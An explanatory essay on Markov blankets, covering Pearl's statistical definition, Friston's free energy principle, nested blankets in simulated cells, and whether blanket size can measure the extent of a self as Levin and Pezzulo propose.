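# Nested Markov blankets as a measure of how far an agent extends, and the objection that they belong to the model

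## What is a Markov blanket, and why is it treated as the edge of an agent?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a system from the rest. Once the values of the blanket variables are known, the variables inside the blanket carry no further information about those outside, and vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, in work on how programs can reason with uncertain evidence. A program can use the blanket to pick out the few variables that bear on a question and ignore the others.

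Since about 2012 the term has also been used in neuroscience, biology and the philosophy of mind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who work with his free energy principle treat the blanket as the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Blankets can enclose smaller blankets, as an organ encloses cells. Some theorists, who also draw on the biologist Michael Levin's account of selves at many scales, therefore use the size and nesting of blankets to measure how far an agent extends. Their critics reply that a blanket depends on the variables and statistical model an analyst chooses, and so cannot settle where an agent ends.

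### Conditional independence

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable B when, for every value of B that can occur,

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b).

An equivalent form is p(y | x, b) = p(y | b), which means that someone who knows B learns nothing more about Y from X.

A chain of three quantities shows how this works. Let X, B and Y each have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. B equals 0.8 times X plus some independent noise, and Y equals 0.8 times B plus fresh noise. Neighbours in the chain then correlate at 0.8. X has no direct effect on Y, yet the two correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because a high X tends to bring a high B and a high B tends to bring a high Y. The partial correlation of X and Y given B measures what remains of their link after one subtracts the part that B accounts for:

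(r_XY − r_XB · r_BY) / √[(1 − r_XB²)(1 − r_BY²)] = (0.64 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.

An observer who sees only that X is 2 should guess 1.28 for Y. If the observer then learns that B is 1, the best guess becomes 0.8 whatever the value of X, so B is a Markov blanket between X and Y. If X and Y had correlated at 0.70 instead, with everything else the same, their partial correlation given B would have been about 0.17. B would not have been a Markov blanket, because it would not have accounted for all of the correlation between X and Y.

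In the example, a partial correlation of zero implies conditional independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian, but Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in their survey, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, that this inference can fail when the variables are not Gaussian or their relations are not linear. They also stress that three different arrangements produce the same pattern: X drives B and B drives Y, Y drives B and B drives X, or B drives both. Finding that B screens X from Y therefore does not, by itself, show which way the influence runs.

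### Pearl's definition

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose nodes are variables. Arrows run from a node (the parent) to the nodes that depend on it directly (its children), and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. A node's Markov blanket in such a graph consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, illustrate the rule with seven numbered nodes. Node 5 has nodes 2 and 3 as parents and nodes 6 and 7 as children, and it shares a child with node 4. Its blanket is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, which leaves only node 1 outside. (Their caption calls node 4 one of the "parents' children", which is a slip for the children's other parent.)

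The algebra behind the rule is short. Suppose that node 1 points to nodes 2 and 3, and that the child which 4 and 5 share is node 7. The joint probability of all seven variables is then a product with one factor for each node:

p(1) · p(2 | 1) · p(3 | 1) · p(4) · p(5 | 2, 3) · p(6 | 5) · p(7 | 4, 5).

Suppose someone knows the value of every node except node 5 and wants to infer that missing value. Four of the seven factors do not contain node 5, so they are constants and cancel. This leaves p(5 | 2, 3) · p(6 | 5) · p(7 | 4, 5). Besides node 5, these three factors contain only nodes 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which make up the blanket. Node 1 influences node 5 through both of 5's parents, but it drops out of the calculation because it adds no information once the parents' values are known.

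Node 4 belongs to the blanket even though it has no effect on node 5 and does not correlate with it until someone observes their shared child. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain why with a version of Pearl's example of a burglar alarm, which reacts to movement in the house and sometimes to power surges. Movement and surges are independent, but once the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. Knowing an effect makes its possible causes dependent on each other, so a blanket that contains a child must also contain the child's other parents. The blanket of "movement" in their network has four members: the burglar and the neighbour's cat (either of which may cause movement), the alarm, and the power surge. A neighbour called John has promised to phone when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes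 phones when it is silent. The blanket of "John phones" contains only the alarm and the tinnitus.

### Any blanket, and the smallest one

In Pearl's original usage, a node can have many blankets. If node 1 is added to the blanket of node 5, the larger set still makes node 5 independent of the remaining variables. Even the set of all the other variables is a blanket, though *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) calls this case trivial. Pearl used a separate term, Markov boundary, for a minimal blanket, meaning one that loses this independence if any member is removed. Bruineberg and colleagues observe that most later writers say "Markov blanket" when they mean the minimal set. Only the minimal set is of interest to anyone who wants to treat the blanket as an edge, because a blanket that contains all the other variables leaves nothing outside it.

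Talk of "the" edge also assumes that there is only one minimal set, which is often true. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) proves, for binary variables, that the Markov boundary is unique whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Uniqueness can fail when one variable fixes another exactly. If a variable C that always equals B is added to the Gaussian chain, then B alone screens X from everything else, but so does C alone, and the probabilities give no reason to choose between them. Parents, children and co-parents in a graph always form a blanket, but if two pathways happen to cancel each other out, a smaller set may also be a blanket, so the boundary can't always be read off the graph.

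A variable's blanket also depends on which other variables are listed. In the chain, the Markov boundary of X is B. An analyst who had never measured B would have to leave it off the list, and the boundary of X would then be Y.

### From nodes to the states of an agent

The definition so far is about probabilities, and it applies to burglar alarms as well as organisms. Its extension to agents comes mainly from *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), which replaces the nodes of a graph with the states of a system that changes over time. A state can be any quantity that helps specify the system's condition, such as a molecule's position or a voltage. Each state changes at a rate that depends partly on the current values of other states and partly on random fluctuations.

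Friston then sorted the states into four groups. Internal states make up the agent's interior, and external states make up its surroundings. The blanket lies between them and consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the interior, and active states, through which the interior affects the surroundings. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, give an equation of motion for each group. They call internal states together with their blanket a "particle", whether it is a speck of dust, a planet or a person. The table combines their equations (without the noise terms) with Friston's example of a cell.

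| States | In a cell | Rate of change depends on | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (η) | the surrounding medium | η, s, a | internal states |
| Sensory (s) | the surface membrane | η, s, a | internal states |
| Active (a) | actin filaments, the protein fibres under the membrane | s, a, μ | external states |
| Internal (μ) | the interior | s, a, μ | external states |

There are twelve possible direct influences between the groups, and the partition rules out four of them. In the cell, a change in the chemistry of the medium can affect the interior and the actin filaments only through the membrane. The interior can affect the medium and the membrane only through the filaments. The remaining influences are allowed, and together they form a loop. The medium changes the membrane, the membrane changes the interior, the interior changes the filaments, and the filaments push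 the cell into a new position, where the medium is different.

This is an idealised cell. A real one makes receptor proteins and inserts them into its own membrane, so its interior appears to act on a sensory state. A modeller would have to route that influence through some active state or treat it as too slow to count. Friston requires a similar difference in speed, in that the pattern of which states influence which must change slowly compared with the states themselves. A candle flame has no blanket on his account, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

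The loop departs from Pearl's definition, since his graphs allow no loops. One way to restore that definition is to wait until the system reaches a steady state, where its states still change but the probability distribution over them does not, and then require conditional independence among the states at a single instant. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa instead require conditional independence between whole trajectories. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that these changes replace Pearl's concept with a different one. Theorists also disagree about whether the absence of the four influences is enough to guarantee conditional independence.

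### The free energy principle

The partition is appealing as an account of an agent's edge because it separates an inside from an outside, allows for perception and action, and applies to bacteria as readily as to humans. Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue that a cell ceases to exist if its blanket decays, because nothing then distinguishes it from its surroundings.

What turned the blanket into a theory of agents, though, was the free energy principle. It is the claim that a system which keeps a blanket over time can be described as if its internal states inferred the causes of its sensory states. Internal and external states both vary with the blanket between them, so a given condition of the blanket goes with a most likely internal state and also with a range of more and less likely external states. A theorist can then read the internal state as if it encoded a probability distribution,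 q, over what lies outside. The free energy of the system is

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + KL[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s, a) ].

The first term, "surprise", is large when the agent is in a condition improbable for a thing of its kind. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from the correct distribution over external states. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Because the blanket screens the inside from the outside, the correct distribution in the second term depends only on the sensory and active states.

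Friston and others derive from this an account of perception and action called active inference. Perception changes internal states so that q moves closer to the correct distribution, and action lowers surprise by changing what the agent senses. Both reduce the mismatch between the agent's sensory states and its generative model, a probability model of how external states produce sensory ones. Friston writes that internal states "will appear to" minimise free energy, which is compatible with the system doing no deliberate reasoning.

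A system can also have a Markov blanket without being an agent in any ordinary sense. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that their formulation covers a pair of coupled pendulums, so they distinguish organisms by a further condition, the ability to modulate their own coupling to the environment. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa likewise define a particle by its blanket alone and call it "cognitive" only if its internal states track what is outside. On either view, a blanket could at most show where an agent's edge lies, and we would need some other reason to think an agent is present.

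### Extent and reach

"How far does an agent extend?" can mean either where the agent's boundary lies or how far its actions carry. The first question is about the agent's extent, which is the variables that its blanket encloses or, where these have locations, the region of space they occupy. The second is about its reach, which is the distance beyond the blanket at which it can make a controlled difference.

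An agent's extent and its reach can vary independently. Imagine two people at identical desks, each with a finger on an identical button. One button lights a lamp in the room and the other opens a sluice gate forty kilometres away. A blanket drawn at the skin encloses the same kinds of variable in both cases, so the two people have the same extent but very different reach. A boulder's blanket, if it has one at all, encloses far more matter than a bee's, but the boulder has no reach because it controls nothing. Its fall may flatten a house, but this doesn't count as reach, which requires a controlled difference, because the boulder cannot steer its fall.

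Friston's partition is directly relevant to an agent's extent but hardly relevant to its reach. Active states are among the things that drive external states, so an agent with a blanket can affect something outside the blanket. How far the effect travels, and whether the agent can correct it on the way, depends on the external states and how they influence one another, which the partition doesn't specify.

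The same facts can sometimes be described as either extent or reach. Kirchhoff and colleagues mention the spider, which detects its prey through vibrations in its web. If the web is among the external states, the spider's extent is small and its reach runs outward along the threads. If the web is part of the blanket, the spider's extent is as wide as the web and its reach begins at the outermost thread.

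## How can blankets sit inside larger blankets?

Nothing in the definition of a Markov blanket forbids it from enclosing smaller ones, and Kirchhoff and colleagues claim that all living things have this nested structure. In their account an organism consists of "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", which run from DNA and organelles through cells, tissues and organs to the whole organism, and then out into parts of its physical and social surroundings. (One of their examples is the water boatman, an insect that carries an air bubble underwater.)

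They assign a blanket to every level because we can tell the organs of a body apart, so each must exist as a separate thing, and a separate thing must have a blanket. This argument will only persuade someone who already accepts the blanket as the criterion for being a thing. A surgeon can tell a liver from a stomach by its colour and texture without checking for conditional independence.

Kirchhoff and colleagues think that a collection of blanketed parts makes a larger blanketed whole only if the behaviour of the collective feeds back on the parts and constrains them. To explain how that could happen, they rely on the ideas that slow collective variables constrain fast local ones and that the same partition recurs at each scale.

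### Slow variables and fast ones

When some quantities in a system change much more slowly than others, the fast quantities adjust to the slow ones. The physicist Hermann Haken called this the "slaving principle". The slow quantities, or order parameters, summarise how the parts are coordinated. Kirchhoff and colleagues cite the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture forms travelling waves of colour. The waves consist only of molecules, but how a molecule reacts at a given moment depends on where the waves are.

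A pair of equations shows the principle at work. Let u be a slow variable and v a fast one, with

du/dt = 0.1u − uv and dv/dt = −10v + u².

Left to itself, v decays in about a tenth of a time unit, while u takes about ten time units to change much. On the timescale of v, u is nearly constant, so v quickly settles where its rate of change is zero, at v = u²/10. Putting this value into the first equation gives du/dt = 0.1u − 0.1u³. If u starts out positive, it settles at 1 and v settles at 0.1. Because v can now be calculated from u, it no longer needs its own equation. But v still limits u, which would otherwise grow forever.

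Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the larger blanket acts as an order parameter, with the parts it encloses as the fast variables. This explains how a whole made only of its parts can still constrain them, but not why the whole should have a blanket. The two equations contain a slow variable and a fast one, but neither screens anything off from anything else. To explain the blanket, we also need to know which parts interact with which.

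### The same partition, one level up

The division into internal, sensory, active and external states can apply again when the units are whole cells. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, explain that this depends on cells interacting only over short distances. If every cell directly affected every other cell, no cell could stand between two others.

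Suppose seven cells sit in a row and each exchanges signals only with its immediate neighbours. Cells 1 and 7 are external, 2 and 6 are sensory, 3 and 5 are active, and 4 is internal. Cell 4 has no direct influence on the sensory or external cells, and the external cells have no direct influence on the active or internal cells. These are the four influences that the partition rules out, so cells 2 to 6 form a larger particle whose members are particles themselves. The smaller blankets don't guarantee the larger one, because if cell 4 released a signal that reached cell 1 directly, the larger partition would fail even though every cell still had an intact membrane.

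The example also shows why the slow variables are needed in addition to the partition. A row of a hundred identical cells contains ninety-six runs of five neighbours, and each run meets the conditions equally well. The pattern of signalling between cells gives no reason to call one run an organ and the other ninety-five arbitrary slices of tissue. A collective variable that constrained only the cells in one run would give such a reason.

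### Friston's recursive construction

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, combined the two ideas in a procedure that anyone can repeat from one scale to the next. It starts with a large number of states that obey equations of the form

dx_n/dt = f_n + Σ_m λ_nm x_m + ω_n.

Here f_n is a baseline rate of change, λ_nm is the strength of state m's influence on state n, and ω_n is a random fluctuation. Many of the λs must be zero, since otherwise every state would influence every other state.

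1. Pick a small cluster of states that interact densely with one another, and call them internal.
2. Find the cluster's blanket by Pearl's rule (parents, children and co-parents). The cluster and its blanket make up one particle. Repeat with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.
3. Eliminate the internal states by putting their average effect, given the blanket, into the blanket's equations. Departures from that average count as noise.
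4. Separate each blanket's behaviour into slow and fast modes, where a mode is a weighted combination of states that decays at a single rate. Keep the slow modes and add the fast ones to the noise.
5. Treat the slow modes as the states of a new system and return to step 1.

Suppose, as an example of step 4, that a particle has two blanket states which obey

db₁/dt = −5.05b₁ + 4.95b₂ and db₂/dt = 4.95b₁ − 5.05b₂.

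Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum b₁ + b₂ decays at a rate of 0.1 and the difference b₁ − b₂ at a rate of 10. After one time unit, the sum still has about 90% of its original value, while the difference has less than 0.01%. Over longer periods, another particle could respond to little except the sum, so only the sum becomes a state at the next level.

The procedure can be repeated because the slow modes obey an equation of the same form as the original. *Parcels and particles* (2020), which applies the method to the brain, describes it as alternating between grouping and reduction. Together, these operations resemble the renormalisation group, a transformation physicists use to relate descriptions of one system at different scales.

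The phrase "blankets of blankets" describes this construction almost literally. Each state at the larger scale is a mixture of blanket states from the smaller scale, and the states inside the smaller blankets are left out. A description of an organ, for example, would include slow changes at the surfaces of its cells, while the chemistry inside them would contribute only an average effect and some noise.

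Besides sparse connections, the result depends on Friston's assumption that the discarded modes are fast enough to count as noise. At one point Friston also assumes that fast and slow modes hardly affect each other. In the two-state example the decay rates differ by a factor of a hundred, so it is obvious which mode to keep. If a tissue had modes with rates spread evenly between 0.1 and 10, an analyst would have to choose a cut-off, and the states at the next level would depend on that choice.

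Friston applied the procedure to a simulated soup of 128 molecules that attract one another when their electrochemical states are similar and repel otherwise. Each molecule has two position, two velocity and three electrochemical variables, which makes 896 states in all. The first round grouped these states into 128 particles, which were the molecules. The next round produced 18 particles, which he compares to cells, and a further round produced two.

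Only five of the 18 particles had any internal states, and only one of the final two did. Towards the end of a round, the remaining states usually all belong to the blankets of particles already found, so the procedure puts them into particles without internal states. It is hard to see how the other 13 particles could be agents on any account that requires internal states to infer something. Friston also chose the number of internal states per particle at each round (one, four and one), and he notes that any system has many possible partitions.

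### Why no scale is privileged

According to Friston, a state is a slow mode of some smaller particle's blanket, and a particle is a set of states. Each definition leads back to the other at a smaller scale, so the account never reaches a bottom level where things have to be defined outright. He introduces the idea with the nursery rhyme about fleas that have lesser fleas upon their backs, "and so, ad infinitum". Because the equation has the same form at every level, you can't tell from it which level it applies to, and Friston concludes that no scale is privileged.

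He illustrates the point by zooming in on a solar system. At the largest scale, the positions, velocities and irradiation of the planets are enough to describe it. Closer in, the description covers a planet's weather and geography, then the movements of commuters in a city, then individual people, and then the neurons in a person's brain. The states hidden inside a blanket at one scale supply the blankets at the next scale down.

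The scales differ, however. From each level to the next, random fluctuations become smaller, and the dynamics become slower because the procedure keeps only slow modes. Friston also singles out the scale that "matters" for the thing in question, which is large enough to suppress random fluctuations but still capable of autonomous behaviour that doesn't settle down. He is not committed to saying that a planet is as much an agent as a person is.

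Still, the exception depends on how a thing behaves, not only on whether it has a blanket. If a liver cell, a liver, a woman and her city all have blankets, someone who asks how far the agent in front of them extends will get four answers. They can use the nesting to rank those answers by size, but they need a further criterion to choose one.

### A simulation with sixteen cells

Friston's procedure finds levels in a system that already has some structure, and in the soup it did so after the molecules had settled. It doesn't explain what would make separate parts organise themselves into a larger particle. Kirchhoff and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that they had "not established" that nested blankets emerge under the right conditions. Their paper was about what such a structure would imply. For evidence that it can emerge, they pointed to a parallel set of simulations, which four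 of the five published with Adeel Razi in a paper by Palacios and colleagues.

The first simulation has sixteen cells on a flat surface. Each cell can move and can release three chemical signals. It senses its own signals and those of the other cells, which weaken with distance d by a factor of e^(−d). A signal falls to 37% of its original strength at a distance of one unit, 14% at two and 5% at three. There is almost no noise.

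Every cell can become an internal, active or sensory cell. It has to infer only its own type, and its internal states encode a probability for each type. All sixteen cells have the same generative model, which specifies what a cell of each type releases and what it should sense from the others.

| Type of cell | Signal it releases | Signals it should sense from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | internal, active |
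| Active | active | internal, active, sensory |
| Sensory | sensory | active, sensory |

The missing entries are the important ones, because internal and sensory cells should sense nothing from each other. This is stricter than the partition described earlier, which lets sensory states influence internal states directly.

Each cell minimises its free energy, which in this model comes down to the squared differences between the signals it predicts and the signals it senses, weighted by their precision, plus a term that keeps its internal states near a default value. Suppose a cell currently gives a probability of 0.8 to being internal, 0.1 to being active and 0.1 to being sensory. It then predicts an internal signal of 0.9 from its neighbours (0.8 + 0.1), an active signal of 1.0 and a sensory signal of 0.2. If the sensory signal is actually 0.6, the cell can reduce the error of 0.4 by moving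 away from the cells that release it. It can also reduce the error by lowering the probability that it is internal. Its own secretions change to match these probabilities, so a cell that infers it is of a certain type becomes a cell of that type. (Palacios and colleagues, like Friston, use words such as "infer" only in an "as if" sense.)

One internal cell ended up in the centre, with a ring of active cells around it and the sensory cells on the outside. The generative model didn't specify how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go. In this respect the simulation goes further than earlier work by Friston, Levin and two colleagues, who had written the target shape into every cell's model. Different random starting points led to the same arrangement, but small changes to how quickly signals weaken or how readily cells move altered it, and some produced more than one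 internal cell.

### Sixteen groups of sixteen

The second simulation adds a level by representing 256 cells in sixteen groups. Each cell has two sets of probabilities, one for its own role within its group and one for the group's role within the whole. The specifications in the table apply at both levels, so a whole group can be internal, active or sensory.

To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group cell by cell and assumed that the average behaviour of the other fifteen matched it. They averaged the cells' signals about the larger scale to give the group's signal to the other groups, and each cell in the simulated group sensed the combined signals that came back.

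The cells again formed a small cluster with an internal cell at its centre, and the groups took up the same layered arrangement around one another. In the group that the paper reports in detail, every cell came to infer that its group was active at the larger scale. The cells' own roles were distinguishable after the first time step, but their inferences about the group took much longer, and one cell remained uncertain until the last step. Palacios and colleagues suggest that this difference in speed may reflect the slaving principle. Free energy fell as the groups organised themselves.

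### How much did the model contain from the start?

The cells' generative model already specifies three roles, two of which exchange no signals with each other. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their method as "explicitly writing down a Markov blanket in these priors" (the assumptions that a cell starts with). The simulation shows that sixteen cells can find an arrangement in space that satisfies those assumptions, even though no cell has a map of it. They could instead have kept moving or settled into a disordered compromise. But the simulation can't show whether cells without such assumptions would form a larger blanket.

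Palacios and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They write in their introduction that the result "does not imply that hierarchical organisation is an emergent feature" of coupled random systems in general. In the discussion, they say that not every ensemble that minimises free energy will organise itself this way. They call the priors "carefully crafted", and say that finding suitable ones is not trivial and becomes harder as the system grows. They suppose that natural selection supplies the priors in real organisms, but they don't simulate this.

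The starting positions also matter more than the repeated runs suggest, because those runs varied them only within a limited range. The simulations show only the final stage of organisation, when the cells are already near their eventual arrangement. Cells that start too far from it may never form a bounded structure. Palacios and colleagues contrast this fragility with real organisms, which have many feedback mechanisms that help them recover from disturbances.

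Other features of the set-up weaken the case for nesting in particular. Palacios and colleagues assigned the cells to groups in advance, so only the cells' roles were left to emerge. The complete ensemble also has no environment. Its outermost cells count as "sensory" because they release and receive the right signals, but there is nothing beyond them to sense or screen off. The signals weaken exponentially with distance but never reach zero. An internal cell two units from a sensory cell still receives 14% of its signal, so any independence between them is approximate. Palacios and colleagues infer this independence from the cells' arrangement and the limited range of their signals.

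*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes reliance on shared assumptions as the general strategy of researchers who use active inference to model organisation at several scales. These researchers show that a larger pattern emerges from the coordinated inferences of its components, provided that the components share a generative model.

### Groups whose members have no such model

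Other researchers have modelled collectives whose members don't start out assuming that they belong to something larger. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) review several examples in *As One and Many*. Ant-like agents can solve a maze together, and simulated particles can move as a flock when each has preferences only about things like its distance from its neighbours. Conor Heins and colleagues went further with the Ising model, a physics model in which each unit, or spin, points either up or down. As *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains, they treated every spin as an active inference agent and derived mathematically that the whole network also performs inference, using its own generative model.

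These results show that a group can perform inference even though its members have no model of the group, but they are weaker evidence that the group has a blanket. Waade and colleagues point out that some models of this kind have no well-defined environment, and that in others it is hard to tell internal states from blanket states. They avoided the problem in their own simulation by fixing the group's blanket in advance. The group chose repeatedly among three options with different probabilities of reward, and they estimated its generative model from its choices. Even in this simple task, the group's model was non-trivially related to its members' models, so knowing what the parts of a nested agent are like may not be enough to know what the whole is like.

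According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a set of interacting agents counts as one larger agent if it has a collective blanket, if coarse-graining yields collective variables that change more slowly than the members do, and if the collective has a steady state. By these criteria, whether a particular team or tissue is a larger agent has to be checked case by case.

Nesting may also be less orderly than the phrase "blankets of blankets" suggests. Friston's procedure produces a tidy hierarchy by assigning each state to exactly one particle at each level. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead looks for candidate blankets around the processes that keep an organism alive, such as metabolism and sensing. It doesn't treat every candidate as real, and it allows them to overlap. Blood sugar, for example, might belong both to the blanket of a process that stores energy and to the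 blanket of one that controls hunger, although neither process contains the other. Where blankets overlap, there may be no single "next larger" blanket, and so no single scale for ranking selves by how many layers they enclose.

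## Does a larger blanket mean a larger self and more control?

Anyone who ranks selves by the size of their blankets needs a reason to think that a larger blanket goes with a larger self. Most of the proposed reasons come from Michael Levin's work on how cells build and repair bodies.

### Levin's definition of a self

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines a self by its goals. A goal here is a state that a feedback system works to bring about by repeatedly comparing current conditions with a set point and acting to reduce the difference. All the parts that together carry out this cycle make up one self. Its boundary is the most distant set of events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate.

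Levin calls the region inside this boundary a "cognitive light cone", after physicists' diagrams of which events can influence which. He draws time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space on the horizontal axis, with the agent at the center, in the present. A tick has a tiny cone because it senses only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog has a long memory, but it can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember for up to about a hundred years, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to change things on the other side of the planet. Levin calls the scheme "semi-quantitative" and says it needs much more work before researchers can apply it directly.

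The light cone overlaps with reach, which covers only the differences that an agent can control, but it also includes events that the agent merely tries to affect. One of Levin's examples is people who worry about the eventual fate of the Sun. That event lies inside their light cone, but it adds nothing to their reach because nobody can yet do anything about it. It adds nothing to their extent either, since the Sun is not part of them. A blanket is meant to mark an agent's extent, so the claim that it also measures the light cone needs an argument.

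### Cells that share signals

Levin's main evidence comes from tissues whose cells communicate through gap junctions, channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells and let electrical signals pass between them. A lone cell can measure only the conditions at its surface. In a connected tissue, a cell in the middle also receives filtered information about events at the edge, and the whole group can respond to those events as a unit.

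The group can also pursue goals that no single cell could have. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a limb, its cells grow a new one and stop when it is complete, although no individual cell regulates anything like the length of a limb. If a surgeon grafts a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb. In tadpoles whose eyes and jaws start out in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths and stop once the face is roughly normal.

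More communication doesn't always produce a larger self. Levin thinks cells have to share signals selectively, because too little sharing leaves them as separate individuals and too much turns them into a uniform mass with no distinct parts. A cell keeps a self of its own only to the extent that it restricts what comes in from its neighbours. Nested blankets are a useful idea here because they describe members that stay distinct while belonging to a larger whole.

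### Cancer as a shrunken self

Levin interprets cancer as the same process in reverse. A cell whose gap junctions shut down loses electrical contact with its neighbours and begins to treat the rest of the body as its environment. It multiplies and moves wherever conditions suit it best. Its self has shrunk in space, from a whole body to a single cell. It has also shrunk in time, because normal cells help maintain a body for up to a century, while cancer cells may kill the body and themselves within a year. In Levin's view the cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, because both work for themselves and the healthy cell simply has a larger self.

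This view predicts that changing how cells communicate can cause or prevent cancer, even without a change in their genes. Levin cites two sets of experiments on tadpoles that manipulated the voltage across cell membranes. In one set, researchers depolarised (reduced the voltage of) a specific group of cells in genetically normal animals, and ordinary pigment cells began to spread like a metastatic cancer. Not every animal was affected, but within each animal all the pigment cells behaved the same way. In the other set, researchers used human cancer genes that normally produce tumours, and prevented the tumours by hyperpolarising cells (increasing their voltage), in some cases with light.

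These results are good evidence that the electrical state of a tissue affects whether its cells keep to the body plan. They are weaker evidence that a self has changed size, because a biologist could accept them and explain them entirely through signalling pathways. As Levin describes the experiments, researchers altered voltages and observed what the cells did, but didn't test whether any set of variables screened off any other.

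It is also hard to find a blanket that shrank. The pigment cell had a membrane both before and after it changed, and a blanket drawn around the tadpole's body still encloses the cell. The change is in whether the cell works to maintain the body or only itself, so we have to know its goals before we can decide which blanket marks its self. A defender of the measure could reply that a cell that no longer responds to its neighbours has dropped out of the larger particle, since the collective variables no longer constrain it. That is a reasonable way to redraw the blanket, but researchers would have to detect the loss of control before they could redraw it.

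### A stem cell's blanket

Levin himself applies the term "Markov blanket" to the tissue around a stem cell. He draws on a proposal that multicellular life began when cells surrounded themselves with their own offspring, because the least surprising neighbour a cell can have is a copy of itself. The offspring stop dividing, specialise, and stand between the stem cell and the outside world. Each additional layer compresses the signals from outside further, so a cell deep in the tissue receives only a summary of its surroundings.

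In this example, the body is a blanket whose interior is a single cell. In the gap junction example, the same kind of tissue is part of the self. "A larger blanket" could therefore mean a larger interior, which would obviously be a larger self, or more shielding around the same interior, which might not be.

### From the blanket to the scale of the self

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, connect the blanket to the light cone directly. They write that the blanket in effect provides "a statistical measure of the scale of its Self", where "its" refers to the agent. Their reasoning has roughly five steps:

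1. An organism has to remain distinct from its surroundings while it senses them and acts on them.
2. A Markov blanket describes this arrangement.
3. The internal states act as a model of what lies outside, and the organism's actions keep certain states within a viable range. Keeping them there is its goal.
4. The blanket therefore marks the boundary of the region that the organism tries to manage.
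5. The size of that region is the scale of its self.

In an extension of this account, as organisms pursue more sophisticated goals, their blankets expand and nest, from boundaries around single cells to larger ones that allow action "at a distance" across tissues, organs and whole bodies.

The fourth step is the weak one, because the things an organism tries to manage can be on either side of its blanket. When a mammal keeps its blood warm or an axolotl's cells rebuild a limb, what they manage is inside the blanket. In cases like these, which include the examples Levin discusses most, a larger blanket does go with a larger goal. But Pezzulo and Levin's own example of a very large light cone is a person who works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, and food prices are outside any blanket we could draw around that person.

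The "region" Pezzulo and Levin describe is part of a "problem space" and may be a range of values, such as temperatures between 36 and 38 °C. A further problem is that a blanket sorts variables into groups and doesn't pick out a range of values for any of them. Two incubators could have identical blankets even if one kept its eggs within a tenth of a degree of the target and the other let them drift by five degrees.

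Pezzulo and Levin add qualifications that make it hard to take "measure" literally. They say the light cone has many dimensions, including spatial range, memory, anticipation and the variety of means an agent can use, and that these need not increase together. A honeybee, for example, can navigate a fairly large area but may have little temporal depth. They also say that nesting "does not necessarily imply progression toward wider agency", and that an organism may sometimes benefit from letting its light cone contract.

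With these qualifications, the claim may only be that organisms with more layers of organisation have tended to evolve larger goals. This correlation is plausible, but it would make the blanket a rough indicator of the size of an organism's goals, as body weight is. Researchers would still need an independent way to measure goals to test how good an indicator it is.

### What number could the size of a blanket be?

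Pezzulo and Levin state the claim without a formula. We could measure a blanket's size in at least three ways: by the number of variables it encloses, the volume it occupies, or the number of levels nested inside it.

Counting variables is the simplest way to measure a blanket's size, but the count depends on how finely the modeller describes the system. One modeller may describe a heart cell with three variables and another with three thousand. Even if everyone agrees on the variables, the blanket and its interior can grow at different rates. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, when agents combine, only their outward-facing blanket states form the blanket of the collective. The blanket states that face other members become internal, as do the parts of the environment through which the members communicate.

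Suppose that two agents each have one internal variable and a blanket of four variables, made up of two sensors and two actuators. One sensor and one actuator of each agent face the other agent, and a single variable describes the air between them. The combined agent still has a blanket of four, the outward-facing sensors and actuators, but it has seven times as many internal variables as either agent alone: the two original ones, the four sensors and actuators that face inwards, and the air.

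*The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) treats the size of a blanket as a surface area. The blanket of a joint system consists of the "faces" of its components' blankets that remain exposed to their common environment, and its area is supposed to increase whenever another component joins. If area means the number of exposed faces, this isn't always true. Five square tiles in the shape of a U have twelve exposed edges. Adding a sixth tile to fill the gap reduces the number to ten.

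Volume can measure how far an agent extends only if the agent's variables have locations. Palacios and colleagues add that a blanket describes a boundary in space only when the interactions between states depend on where those states are. This is often true inside a body, because molecules mostly affect other molecules close by. Whatever separates two groups of molecules statistically therefore tends to lie between them physically as well, as a cell's membrane does. Some structures inside cells have no membrane, and their blanket may be the surface where one liquid meets another.

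Palacios and colleagues also point out that a blanket need not be a continuous surface. They suggest that the brain's blanket might include all its sensory receptors and all the junctions between nerves and muscles, which are scattered through the body as far as the fingertips. The brain and its blanket states add up to a small fraction of the body's volume, but the smallest undivided region that contains them all takes in most of the body, including organs such as the liver that belong to neither.

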